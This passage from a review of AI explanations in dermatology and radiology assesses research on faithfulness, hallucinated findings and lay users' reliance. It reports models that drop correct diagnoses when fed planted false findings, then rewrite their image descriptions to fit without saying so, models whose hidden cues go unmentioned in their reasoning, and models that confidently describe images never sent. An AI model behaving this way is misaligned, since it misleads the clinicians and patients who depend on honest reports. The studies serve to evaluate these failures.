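When a single model both diagnoses and explains, the order matters. If it gives the diagnosis first, it is again writing reasons to fit a fixed $y$, although at least the same network produced both. If it writes the reasons first, as SkinGPT-R1 does, the diagnosis can depend on them, $y = f(x, e)$, and the argument from two classifiers no longer applies. Only experiments can show how often the diagnosis actually depends on the reasons.

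### A benign mole that fits the description

The dysplastic nevus that the classifier of Xu and colleagues mistook for melanoma shows how little an explainer has to invent. GPT-4V, which had "melanoma" as its starting point, counted the mole's uneven shape, border and colour against it. According to Xu and colleagues, its explanations rarely contained made-up or wrong clinical signs, but they frequently cited criteria that were only partly present or hard to make out. (Texts that describe things absent from the image are a separate problem.)

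Few moles are perfectly symmetrical, so the statement that the two halves don't match may be true. The mistake is the unstated step from "somewhat asymmetric" to "asymmetric enough to suggest melanoma", and the ABCDE rule gives no threshold to justify that step. An explainer that started from "nevus" could have described the same outline as fairly even for a mole of its kind, which might have been just as defensible.

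Even specialists have trouble judging whether such an explanation is correct. Three dermatologists scored the study's explanations, including the heatmaps and retrieved images, and their agreement on correctness had a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Xu and colleagues concede that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone, and they used the first text that GPT-4V produced for each image without selecting or refining it. A more cautious prompt might have produced a vaguer explanation, but that explanation would still have supported a diagnosis of melanoma.

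### What a convincing text is worth as evidence

One way to test whether an explainer can justify any diagnosis is to ask it why a photograph shows a melanoma, then ask in a new session why the same photograph shows a nevus. If a reader finds both lists of reasons equally convincing, neither helps to decide between the diagnoses. If one list is noticeably weaker, the explainer is responding to something in the photograph that favours the other diagnosis.

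The result matters because a convincing text is evidence for a diagnosis only so far as such texts are rarer when the diagnosis is wrong. In the lay experiment the AI was right on ten images out of twelve, so before reading anything a participant who knew this should have given odds of 5 to 1, or 83.3 per cent, that it was right about any one image. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the explainer writes a convincing text in 95 per cent of the cases where the AI is right and in 90 per cent of those where it is wrong. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two figures:

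$$\frac{5}{1} \times \frac{0.95}{0.90} \approx 5.28$$

Odds of 5.28 to 1 are a probability of 84.1 per cent, so reading a persuasive, well-organised list of reasons changes a sensible reader's estimate by less than one percentage point.

In an example with 1,200 images, the AI is right about 1,000 and wrong about 200, so the probability that a diagnosis is right is 83.3 per cent. The explainer writes convincing texts for 950 of the right diagnoses and 180 of the wrong ones. A convincing text therefore raises the probability only to 84.1 per cent (950 out of 1,130). An unconvincing text is more informative because it lowers the probability to 71.4 per cent (50 out of 70), but readers see one in only 70 of the 1,200 cases. For a convincing text to raise the probability to 95 per cent, the explainer would have to write one for no more than a quarter of the wrong diagnoses. A prompt that forbids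 refusal and asks only for supporting reasons makes that less likely.

An explainer that did well on this test would still not be faithful to the classifier. A language model that is good at assessing moles might argue less convincingly for melanoma whenever the classifier has wrongly diagnosed it, which would be useful evidence about the mole. But that evidence would amount to a second opinion, and anyone who wants one would do better to ask the model for its own diagnosis without showing it the classifier's label.

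### When the suggested answer contradicts the image

Several experiments suggest that many image-reading models rely more on the words in the prompt than on the image. Explainers that relied mainly on the image would give weaker reasons for wrong labels. In *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) gave six openly available models a chest X-ray or an eye scan together with the patient's written report, and asked for a yes-or-no diagnosis. They then replaced either the image or the report with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. Replacing the image made little difference, but replacing the report often lowered accuracy far below chance. On the chest X-rays, Qwen-2 VL and LLaVA 1.5 went from a right answer to a wrong one in more than 60 per cent of cases.

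It is reasonable to trust a medical report, which often comes close to stating the diagnosis. The finding is still discouraging for the use of language models as explainers, because a classifier's label in the prompt also comes close to stating the diagnosis.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whatever its user suggests. The largest test of it on medical images is probably *EchoBench*, by Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025). It has 2,122 images with multiple-choice questions about the diagnosis, and 90 prompts that push a wrong answer. Some prompts imitate an overconfident doctor, a student quoting a professor, or a patient who has read something online. The sycophancy rate, the share of answers that match the wrong suggestion, was 59.15 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 45.98 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lowest of the commercial models. Yuan and colleagues write that most medical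 models exceed 95 per cent, but in their table only two of the four do, LLaVA-Med (98.75 per cent) and Qilin-Med-VL (97.71 per cent).

These rates probably overstate what would happen in ordinary use. Yuan and colleagues kept only prompts that had induced sycophantic answers in preliminary trials. The rates also include cases in which the model would have picked the same wrong answer anyway, and GPT-4.1 answered incorrectly about a third of the time with no suggestion. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may resist such suggestions better, but a small 2026 study gives some reason to doubt this.

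*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested four Claude models set up as agents that could call other software while working on a question. Each agent looked at a radiology image, answered a yes-or-no question about it and gave a one-sentence reason. The researchers then introduced a false finding, made by reversing the true answer, and asked again. The false finding came either from an image-analysis tool that the agent had chosen to call or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

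| Model | Correct answers at the start | Abandoned after the tool's false finding | Abandoned after the "radiologist's" false finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 7.7% | 76.9% |

Opus 5 abandoned one of 13 correct answers because of the tool's finding and 10 of 13 because of the supposed radiologist's. The word "radiologist" may not explain the difference, because the tool's finding came as structured data and only on request, while the radiologist's came as prose that the agent could not avoid. Sonnet 5's results overstate its resistance to the tool's false finding, because in 7 of its 15 cases it never called the tool and so never saw that finding.

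The explanations the agents wrote afterwards matter most here because they come close to a label-swap test. On one chest X-ray, Opus 5 first wrote that both halves of the diaphragm kept their normal dome shape, with "no flattening to suggest hyperinflation". After reading that a radiologist disagreed, it described the same X-ray as showing overexpanded lungs with "loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour". Each description reads as if it came from a careful look at the image. A doctor who saw only the second could not tell that the model had changed its assessment, or why.

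Roy and colleagues sorted the answers that agents abandoned into eleven groups by model and condition. In ten groups the agents never mentioned disagreeing with the false finding, and in the eleventh they did so in 2 of 13 cases. In every group, agents cited the image as the basis for at least two thirds of their new reasons. When agents were told to verify automated findings against the image, errors caused by the tool fell from 83.3 to 50.0 per cent for Haiku 4.5 and from 20.0 per cent to zero for Sonnet 5, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Agents that still accepted the false finding after this instruction were no more candid in the reasons they gave.

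The audit used 20 questions instead of the planned 251, so the percentages are rough. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the four models tested, labelled the reasons, and no human checked its labels. Still, the difference between 1 and 10 out of 13 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The explanation a model gives with a wrong answer doesn't always match that answer. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) pressured four small open models over up to ten turns of conversation. In half of the conversations, the simulated user also attached a fake prescription that stated the wrong answer. Unless the system prompt warned them that the documents were synthetic, the models abandoned 80.1 per cent of 6,488 correct answers, nearly always by the third turn. The prescription had no consistent effect. Under one script, it raised the share of answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned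 from 45.9 to 89.6 per cent. Under another, it lowered the share for Qwen3-VL-8B from 77.7 to 50.9 per cent, apparently because the suspicious document led that model to re-examine the image.

In 915 of the conversations without a warning, a model dismissed the prescription in words but still gave the right answer. In 40 per cent of these, it later switched to the wrong one. Some replies contradicted themselves. In a version of the test with the warning, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "No" when asked whether a scan showed both kidneys, then explained that the scan clearly showed both. The explanation was correct and the answer was wrong, which is the opposite of what one would fear from a persuasive explainer.

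A careful reader could at least catch that contradiction. Ahmed and colleagues found such contradictions common in their small models, but they cite *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) as a sign that large reasoning models behave differently. If stronger models keep their reasons consistent with their answers, as Opus 5 did with the diaphragm, readers lose one of the few visible warnings. The experiments differ too much to establish this, so it deserves a direct test.

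Aranya and Desai (2026), in *To Agree or To Be Right?*, tested six models on 1,151 medical cases and found that those least prone to inventing findings were the most sycophantic. An explainer chosen because it seldom invents findings may therefore still agree with a user who is wrong.

### Whether the stated reasons drive the answer

For models that write their reasons before their diagnosis, researchers mostly measure faithfulness by adding a cue to the prompt that ought to be irrelevant, such as a hint at one of the options. They then check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the cue. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that cues could change text-only models' answers without appearing in their reasons.

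Moll and colleagues later applied the method to chest X-rays, as described in *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Basu and colleagues, 2026). The cue they added was a fake opinion from a radiologist, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image. Text cues changed the explanations more than image cues did, and a model's accuracy was a poor indicator of the quality of its explanations.

A planted cue can only show that an explanation left out the cue, and the explanation might still be accurate about everything else that influenced the answer. Bhowal and colleagues therefore test the stated reasons directly. They have a medical model answer a yes-or-no question and write its reasoning, then change one clinical detail in that reasoning and check whether the answer changes to match. For example, if the model answered "yes" and wrote that the heart appears enlarged, changing "enlarged" to "normal"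 should change the answer to "no" if the model uses its reasoning.

The researchers ran this test on two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. In one version, they showed the model the altered text as evidence. In the other, they put the altered text in place of the model's own words and let the model continue from there.

| Answers that followed the edit | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Edit shown as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
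| Edit placed in the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Same placement, edits to whether a finding is present | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Same placement, edits to left or right | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Bhowal and colleagues consider the second row the better test and conclude that both models use their stated reasons most of the time. This is the best evidence so far that a medical image model's written reasoning can affect its answer. Still, in roughly a quarter of LLaVA-Med's cases and over a third of MedGemma's, the answer did not change to match the reasoning.

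The encouraging figures should be discounted somewhat because LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged under eleven words. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the only reasoning is that it appears enlarged, reversing that sentence nearly rewrites the answer. A model that then changes its answer has shown that it avoids contradicting itself, but not that it worked from evidence to a conclusion. The test also can't show whether the model read the original sentence off the image or guessed it, because its answer would follow the edit either way.

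The bottom row of the table is the most worrying for doctors, although it rests on only 29 and 38 cases. Changing "left" to "right" in the reasoning usually left the answer unchanged, so the models' statements about the side of the body had little influence on their conclusions. Mistakes about side can lead to treatment on the wrong part of the body. *S-Chain* (2025) found a related weakness in models trained to reason about marked regions of medical images. These models often named anatomical structures but gave little attention to the coordinates of the region they were meant to describe.

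Three of the studies above (Roy et al., Ahmed et al. and Bhowal et al.) drew their questions from VQA-RAD, a public collection of only about 315 images, so they are less independent than they seem. None of the three used photographs of skin.

A model that discloses more of what influenced it may not resist those influences any better. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) examined this with general models and non-medical pictures. In the main comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to name the colour of a polygon in 50 scenes that it had got right without any cue. When marks on the image endorsed a wrong colour, it chose that colour 44 times and mentioned the marks in only 4 of those answers. When the researchers added a written hint at the same wrong colour, it gave the wrong answer 49 times and mentioned a cue in 43 of those answers. It therefore disclosed cues much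 more often but resisted them slightly less. Most of the new mentions were of the written hint alone. The marks are the closer parallel to a ruler that affects a classifier's output, and the model mentioned them in only 8 of the 49 wrong answers.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also asked the model to describe its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. On 40 matched scenes, the number of wrong answers that mentioned no cue fell from six to zero. The model followed the cue in 39 of the 40 scenes both with and without the request.

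## When the text does not match the image

An explanation that is unfaithful to the classifier can still describe the photograph correctly. A trained reader can check the description against the photograph, but some mismatches are much easier to catch than others.

### Invented, missed, misread and vague findings

The best-known error is reporting a finding that is not in the image. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which ChatGPT-4o described a compression fracture on a CT scan of a normal spine. Anyone who can read such a scan will look for the fracture and see that there isn't one.

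When a model misses a finding, its text contains no statement about that finding for the reader to check. Das, Sakib and Ahmed (2025), in *Trustworthy Medical Imaging with Large Language Models*, gave six chatbots a chest X-ray with fluid around both lungs. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported fluid on both sides, Grok 3 only on the right, Copilot and Perplexity only on the left, and Claude Sonnet 4 none at all. A doctor who reads "left-sided, large" and checks the left lung will find the fluid and may not check the right lung.

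A model can also pick out the right part of an image and misinterpret it. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) shows a melanoma with very little pigment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra diagnosed with 95 per cent confidence as a basal cell carcinoma, which is more common and usually less dangerous. A reader more or less has to be able to diagnose the lesion unaided to catch that error.

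Checking an explanation against the image, even carefully, does not catch criteria that are too vague. GPT-4V's statement that the two halves of the dysplastic nevus did not match was probably true, but it would be true of most moles.

Published hallucination rates mainly count invented findings, the errors a careful expert is most likely to notice. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) explicitly excludes omitted findings from its definition, along with any claim that the image alone cannot settle. Von der Stück and colleagues counted invented findings and cases where the model mistook the body part or type of scan. Under either definition, a model could lower its hallucination rate by writing less.

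A yes-or-no test does measure omissions. According to Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يفشل في امتحان قراءة صور الأشعة* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5 whether single frontal X-rays showed a wrist fracture, in a study published in *Emergency Radiology*. GPT-5 missed 83 of 170 fractures and reported fractures in 59 of 200 normal images. Its accuracy was 61.6 per cent, while answering "no" every time would have scored 54 per cent. These figures exclude 26 images on which GPT-5 gave no clear answer.

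### Where a description can come from, if not the image

A language model generates each word from its whole input, and the image is only part of that input. If the prompt mentions an elderly patient with fever and a cough, the model is likely to write "pneumonia" and describe its usual appearance on an X-ray, whatever the image shows. The wording of a question can also suggest the answer. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) points out that a model can learn that certain phrasings are nearly always followed by "yes" in chest X-ray collections. Even with no hint in the prompt, a model trained on thousands of reports can predict fairly well what they usually contain.

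Training does little to discourage this, because it rewards the right answer however the model reaches it. OpenAI's o3 scored 67 per cent on a Japanese radiology board exam from the text of the questions alone and 72 per cent when the images were added, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*.

Von der Stück and colleagues, at the university hospital RWTH Aachen, showed the effect of clinical text on a more realistic task. They took 180 cases from the hospital's archive, 60 each of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, and two radiologists selected the single image from each case that best showed the disease. Seven models read every image twice. In the first prompt, the researchers asked only for the most likely diagnosis. In the second, they gave the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and also asked which finding had led to the diagnosis.

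Six of the seven models were general-purpose: Google's Gemini 2.0 and Vision AI, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Perplexity AI and LLaVA-1.6. The seventh, LLaVA-Med-v1.5, was built for medicine. The researchers used them between December 2024 and March 2025, so the results apply to commercial systems that are now several generations old.

Accuracy over both rounds was 20.7 per cent for CT, 17.3 per cent for X-rays and 13.9 per cent for MRI. Clinical context raised overall accuracy from 10.6 to 24.0 per cent. Context also helps radiologists, partly because they then know where to look. But the models' explanations often attributed their answers to the symptoms or the patient's age and sex, without mentioning any specific feature of the image. A third round with the context but no image would have shown how much of the 24.0 per cent accuracy was possible from the text alone.

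Two radiologists found hallucinations in 74.4 per cent of the outputs. Nearly all involved invented findings. Only 4.6 per cent of outputs misidentified the body part or the type of scan, as when ChatGPT-4o mistook a knee for an elbow. The hallucination rate may partly reflect how often the models were wrong, because the first prompt did not ask for findings and a wrong diagnosis such as "compression fracture" could itself count as an invented finding.

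The radiologists also judged whether the findings each model described would fit its diagnosis, regardless of whether they were in the image. For Gemini 2.0, the most accurate model, the findings fitted the diagnosis in 172 of 180 cases, but with the same clinical context the diagnosis was right in only 65. Only 8 descriptions failed to fit, so at least 107 of the 115 wrong diagnoses, or 93 per cent, came with findings that fitted them. This is slightly worse than the 90 per cent assumed for illustration in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule. Learning that Gemini's findings fit its diagnosis would raise the chance that the diagnosis was right from 36.1 per cent to at most 37.8 per cent.

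LLaVA, the least accurate model, gave fitting findings in only about half its cases, so its text at least exposed some of its errors. A newer model can also write well while inventing findings. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cutaneous Lesion Recognition*, rated GPT-5's texts about two fungal skin infections as excellent but reported a hallucination rate of 21.76 per cent. Their task was too different to compare this rate with the Aachen figure.

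### Changing the image and keeping the question

Changing only the image tests whether a model uses it. Restrepo and colleagues swapped images and reports between patients with opposite diagnoses, and swapping the reports hurt performance far more than swapping the images. When given only one input, many models still did reasonably well with the report but much worse with the image. Confidence scores didn't help identify the errors. For LLaVA-Med and Llama 3.2, higher confidence went with lower accuracy after the reports were swapped. Restrepo and colleagues left commercial systems such as GPT and Gemini for future work.

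A patient's report can give away the diagnosis, so a stricter test removes it. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, most of them about whether a particular finding was present. They then replaced the X-ray with another patient's. If the new patient's X-ray has the same label for that finding, the answer should stay the same, and if it has the opposite label, the answer should change. Subtracting one rate of change from the other gives a measure of image use:

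$$S = c_{\text{opposite}} - c_{\text{same}}$$

Here $c_{\text{opposite}}$ and $c_{\text{same}}$ are the percentages of originally correct answers that changed after each kind of swap. A perfect reader would score 100, and a system that gave the same answer regardless of the image would score 0. The test needs both swaps because a model that changes its answer at random when the image changes would look responsive with only one of them.

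| System | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image classifier, no text) | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

(Gemma's $S$ is slightly off the difference between its two rates because it rests on fewer cases.)

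Even the systems that clearly used the image left around half of their correct answers unchanged when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. This affects how to interpret the earlier finding by Bhowal and colleagues that LLaVA-Med's answers usually followed edits to its written reasoning. A model's answer can depend on its stated reasons while neither depends on the image, although the two studies may have used different versions of LLaVA-Med.

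Ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed this. Lotfinia and colleagues tested a medical language model that received only the questions, and it scored 55.3 per cent on the full set, ahead of both Mistral and LLaVA-Med. On a subset where every finding was present, it scored 91.8 per cent because it nearly always answered "yes". On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0 and 82.0 per cent, and the systems scored between 50.0 and 73.0 per cent.

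The models that used the image were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the region that radiologists had marked. Asking a model again may not show whether it relied on the image either. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) report in *Conviction Without Evidence* that how consistently a medical model gives the same verdict is independent of how well that verdict is grounded in the image.

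### Images that never arrived

The most extreme test is to provide no image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to models without any image. All the leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions typical of benchmark testing, most models did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

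The questions are leading, since they imply that a picture is attached and sometimes that it shows a disease, but a patient asking about a photograph that failed to upload would also be asking a leading question. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose a skin picture that did not exist, and did the same for four other kinds of medical image. "Normal" and refusals were among the most common answers, but answers naming a disease outnumbered them in total, and melanoma was one of the most frequent.

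*Hearsay* (2026) lists ways a model in a hospital could receive text about a patient without the scan. The software may fail to retrieve the scan, it may link to the patient's record without the scan, or one AI agent may pass another only a description of the patient. The paper's main finding is that diagnoses made without an image vary with the demographic details in the text.

Not every model behaves this way. When Lotfinia and colleagues removed the X-ray, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any questions about findings. When they substituted a photograph of a cat, it replied "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest" 1,562 times.

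Asadi and colleagues also report that four leading models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on six widely used benchmarks when the images were removed. This figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes lucky guesses. A model that gets 75 per cent of yes-or-no questions right with the image and guesses at random without it would still keep 67 per cent of its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues say they are not claiming that models never use images.

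In another experiment, they trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On questions held back from training, it beat the leading multimodal models, and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. The model had evidently learned patterns in the questions, yet it could produce what looked like a description of an X-ray.

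### Where current models stand

Much of this evidence concerns models from 2025 or small open ones, and image reading has improved since. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found GPT-5 markedly better than GPT-4o at using images to refine a conclusion, though only moderately accurate on brain tumours and not quite ready for independent clinical use. In *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026), a test on neurological disorders, models did well at recognising basic facts about a scan, such as its type, but differed far more in how well they diagnosed from it. Correctly naming the type of MRI scan is therefore weak evidence that the rest of a report is accurate.

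Models have improved fastest on Radiology's Last Exam, a set of difficult cases compiled by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. In September 2025, the best model scored about 30 per cent and radiologists scored 83 per cent. Two months later, the lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported 51 per cent for Gemini and 45 per cent for trainees.

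The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* covers a second version, with 200 cases and 16 models. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. The main score also depends on confidence. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. On this measure, the radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 points and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The gap matters for explanations because a reader needs some warning when the model is unsure.

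Skin lesions may be harder for general models. Lynch, a dermatologist, published an informal test on his laboratory's website in October 2026. It has not been peer reviewed, but he describes the method clearly. He drew 200 biopsied lesions at random from a public collection, half of them harmless and half needing treatment or follow-up. For each lesion, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 received a close-up and a dermatoscopic image and chose one of six diagnoses or "unsure". For comparison, Lynch further trained Inception v3, an image classifier that Google first published in 2015, on 68,011 skin images.

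| Correct diagnoses | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lesions (200) | 84 | 85 | 125 |
| Melanoma (30) | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma (25) | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma (25) | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis (20) | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Benign mole (50) | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis (50) | 13 | 6 | 26 |

The language models were right about 42 per cent of the time and the old network 62 per cent, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But the network had an advantage because its training images came from the archive of the same collaboration that released the test images. Lynch removed the test lesions and all other pictures of the same patients before training, but the two sets may still resemble each other in ways that clinic photographs would not.

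GPT-6 Astra identified all 25 basal cell carcinomas, but it gave that diagnosis for 75 lesions, which makes its perfect score less impressive. Fourteen of the 75 were melanomas. Many of those patients would probably still have had a biopsy, because a doctor would not ignore a suspected basal cell carcinoma. The old network missed 17 melanomas and took 14 of them for harmless growths, which is arguably the worse mistake. Its lead on melanoma (13 against 11 and 8) could easily be due to chance.

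In a larger and more careful comparison, published in *JAMA Dermatology*, Anriot and colleagues (2026) tested 652 physicians against specialist classifiers, but no language models, on 1,117 cases that deliberately included rare and difficult lesions. LaGrego (2026) reports in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that physicians choosing among nine categories averaged 65.9 per cent, and those with over ten years' experience of dermoscopy reached 74.2 per cent. PanDerm, the specialist model that SkinGPT-R1 learned from, scored 72.2 per cent, and an older network scored 56.7 per cent.

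PanDerm separated benign from malignant lesions better than the physicians did, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 against 0.65, although the experts still caught the largest share of cancers. A version that received only dermatoscopic images scored 72.2 per cent. A version that also received clinical photographs and patient details scored lower, at 66.3 per cent.

### Pairing a specialist classifier with a language model

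These results seem to support having a specialist classifier make the diagnosis and a language model explain it. This keeps the more accurate diagnosis, but the language model, which is worse at reading the lesion, still has to describe it.

Lynch's figures give a rough idea of how often this would matter. In some diagnoses, the network labelled more lesions correctly than GPT-6 Astra did. Those leads add up to 43, so Astra must have been wrong on at least 43 of the 125 lesions that the network got right. The sum for Claude Fable 5.1 is also 43. Either language model would therefore have to justify a diagnosis it had not reached from the same images for about a third of the correct labels. Given the label, it might identify the relevant features, as a student often does, or it might list the textbook features of the disease whether or not the lesion has them.

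A poor explanation can do harm even when the diagnosis is correct. If the text describes blue-grey areas and a dermatologist finds none in the image, she has some reason to doubt the label, though the classifier may never have relied on such areas. The more carefully she checks, the more likely she is to reject a correct diagnosis because of the explainer's mistake.

The gap between specialist and general models may be smaller elsewhere. In the chest X-ray study by Lotfinia and colleagues, the image classifier had a balanced accuracy of 68.5 per cent on questions about findings, compared with 62.3 per cent for the weakest of the three multimodal models that used the image. The study did not test any of the largest commercial models.

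Developers could apply the swap test to the explainer by keeping the label "melanoma" and replacing the photograph with one of a different mole. If the list of reasons hardly changes, it describes melanoma in general and not the patient's mole. Asadi and colleagues similarly recommend comparing a system's answers with and without the image while it is in use. They report that in a companion study on heart imaging, checks of this kind completely stopped the system from describing missing images without reducing its diagnostic accuracy. Such checks would protect a patient whose photograph failed to upload, but they would not stop a model from misreading a photograph it received.

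## How lay people respond, and why fluent text convinces them

Most people who ask an AI about their skin lack the training to notice when a text misdescribes a mole. In the first of two experiments, Xu and colleagues tested how 623 lay people used written reasons when the AI's diagnosis was right and when it was wrong. With text, accuracy rose by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and fell by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. Xu gives these results for the *Nature Medicine* version in an article from Columbia DBMI, and they match the preprint of December 2025, which is the source of the detailed figures here.

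### Twelve moles per person

Xu and colleagues recruited the participants in spring 2024 through Facebook groups and Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. None had a medical background, and their average age was 33. They read a tutorial on the ABCDE rule, tried two practice questions with feedback, and then judged twelve photographs as melanoma or nevus, rating their confidence each time. The photographs came from a pool of 82, half melanomas and half nevi, with equal numbers of light-skinned and dark-skinned patients. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the four kinds of advice and one of the two orders of work. Everyone saw ten correct predictions and two wrong ones.

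Only the people who judged each mole before seeing the advice had a round without AI. The before-and-after figures therefore appear to come from about half of the participants, or fewer than 80 people for each kind of advice.

Across all four kinds, accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent, but anyone who had always copied the AI would have scored 83.3 per cent. On average, participants would have done better to follow the AI more often, which makes it harder to claim that they trusted it too much.

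Nearly all of the gain from the advice came from fewer false alarms about benign moles (nevi). Accuracy on these rose by 11.1 percentage points, while accuracy on melanomas rose by 0.5 points, which is well within what chance would produce (p = 0.553).

The advice may also have made participants' accuracy more equal across skin tones. Before the advice, they were 3.3 points more accurate on light skin than on dark, and afterward the gap was 1.7 points. Xu and colleagues present this as a reduced disparity, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.356).

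### What the written reasons added

Participants' accuracy changed by these amounts, in percentage points, between their own first answers and their answers after the advice:

| Advice | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Text produced the largest gains on images the AI got right and the largest losses on images it got wrong. All four average gains are statistically significant, but the differences between them are much less certain. The average gain with text was 2.9 points larger than with label-only advice, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. The larger gain when the AI was right (p = 0.183) and the larger loss when it was wrong (p = 0.108) could also be due to chance.

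One comparison, of how strongly the advice influenced people, did fall below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. People who move towards the AI's answer do better on the images it got right and worse on the images it got wrong, so the gain and the loss added together measure that influence. The total was 23.2 points for label-only advice and 34.5 for text, a difference of 11.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6, p = 0.032). Text may therefore have influenced people anywhere from slightly more to nearly twice as much as a label alone.

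In their main text, Xu and colleagues report a difference of 4.8 points (p = 0.035) from a different statistical model. Neither result would be significant under a strict correction for comparing three formats with label-only advice, which would lower the threshold to about 0.017. An experiment outside medicine makes the finding more believable. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct.

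Every kind of advice reduced accuracy on images the AI got wrong by more than it improved accuracy on images the AI got right, a finding that Ghassemi, a senior member of the team, stresses in Zewe's article. Much of this difference arises because participants had more right answers that bad advice could change than wrong answers that good advice could correct. Suppose that their first answers were right 70 per cent of the time on both kinds of image. Good advice could then improve only 30 out of 100 answers, while bad advice could make 70 out of 100 worse.

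On that assumption, people who read text gave up about 45 per cent of their disagreements with the AI when it was right and 30 per cent when it was wrong. With label-only advice, they gave up about 29 and 21 per cent. Both groups yielded somewhat more readily when the AI was right, which suggests that they were still looking at the moles. Text increased yielding by roughly half whether the AI was right or wrong. If it had helped people tell good advice from bad, it should have increased yielding only when the AI was right.

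### Poor texts and misplaced confidence

Xu and colleagues classed an explanation as poor if the three dermatologists' average score for either its accuracy or its informativeness was below 3 out of 5. When the AI was right and the explanation was poor, text raised participants' accuracy by about 11 points more than heatmaps did and 9 points more than similar images did. Both differences are significant, although the p-values in the main text (0.002 and 0.011) are smaller than those in the supplementary tables (0.020 and 0.041). When the explanations were good, the three formats helped about equally.

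In the preprint, poor quality did not visibly weaken an explanation's effect on non-experts. Zewe goes further and reports that they found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. When the AI was right, poor texts did raise accuracy by nearly 10 points more than good ones, but neither of the two terms that make up this difference is significant. The researchers also could not assign quality at random, so GPT-4V may have written its worst texts about the most difficult moles, on which participants had the most room to improve.

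When the AI was wrong, even well-rated texts lowered participants' accuracy by 12 points more than well-rated heatmaps did (p = 0.033). The dermatologists had rated an explanation's accuracy by how well it fitted the photograph, and a text can fit the photograph while supporting the wrong diagnosis, as with the dysplastic nevus.

On images that the AI got wrong, participants' confidence was also significantly less correlated with their accuracy with text than with the other kinds of advice (p < 0.001). This evidence is limited because each person saw only two such images, so their accuracy on them could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. The test also compares correlations, which show whether more confident people are more often right, but not whether people's confidence matches how often they are right.

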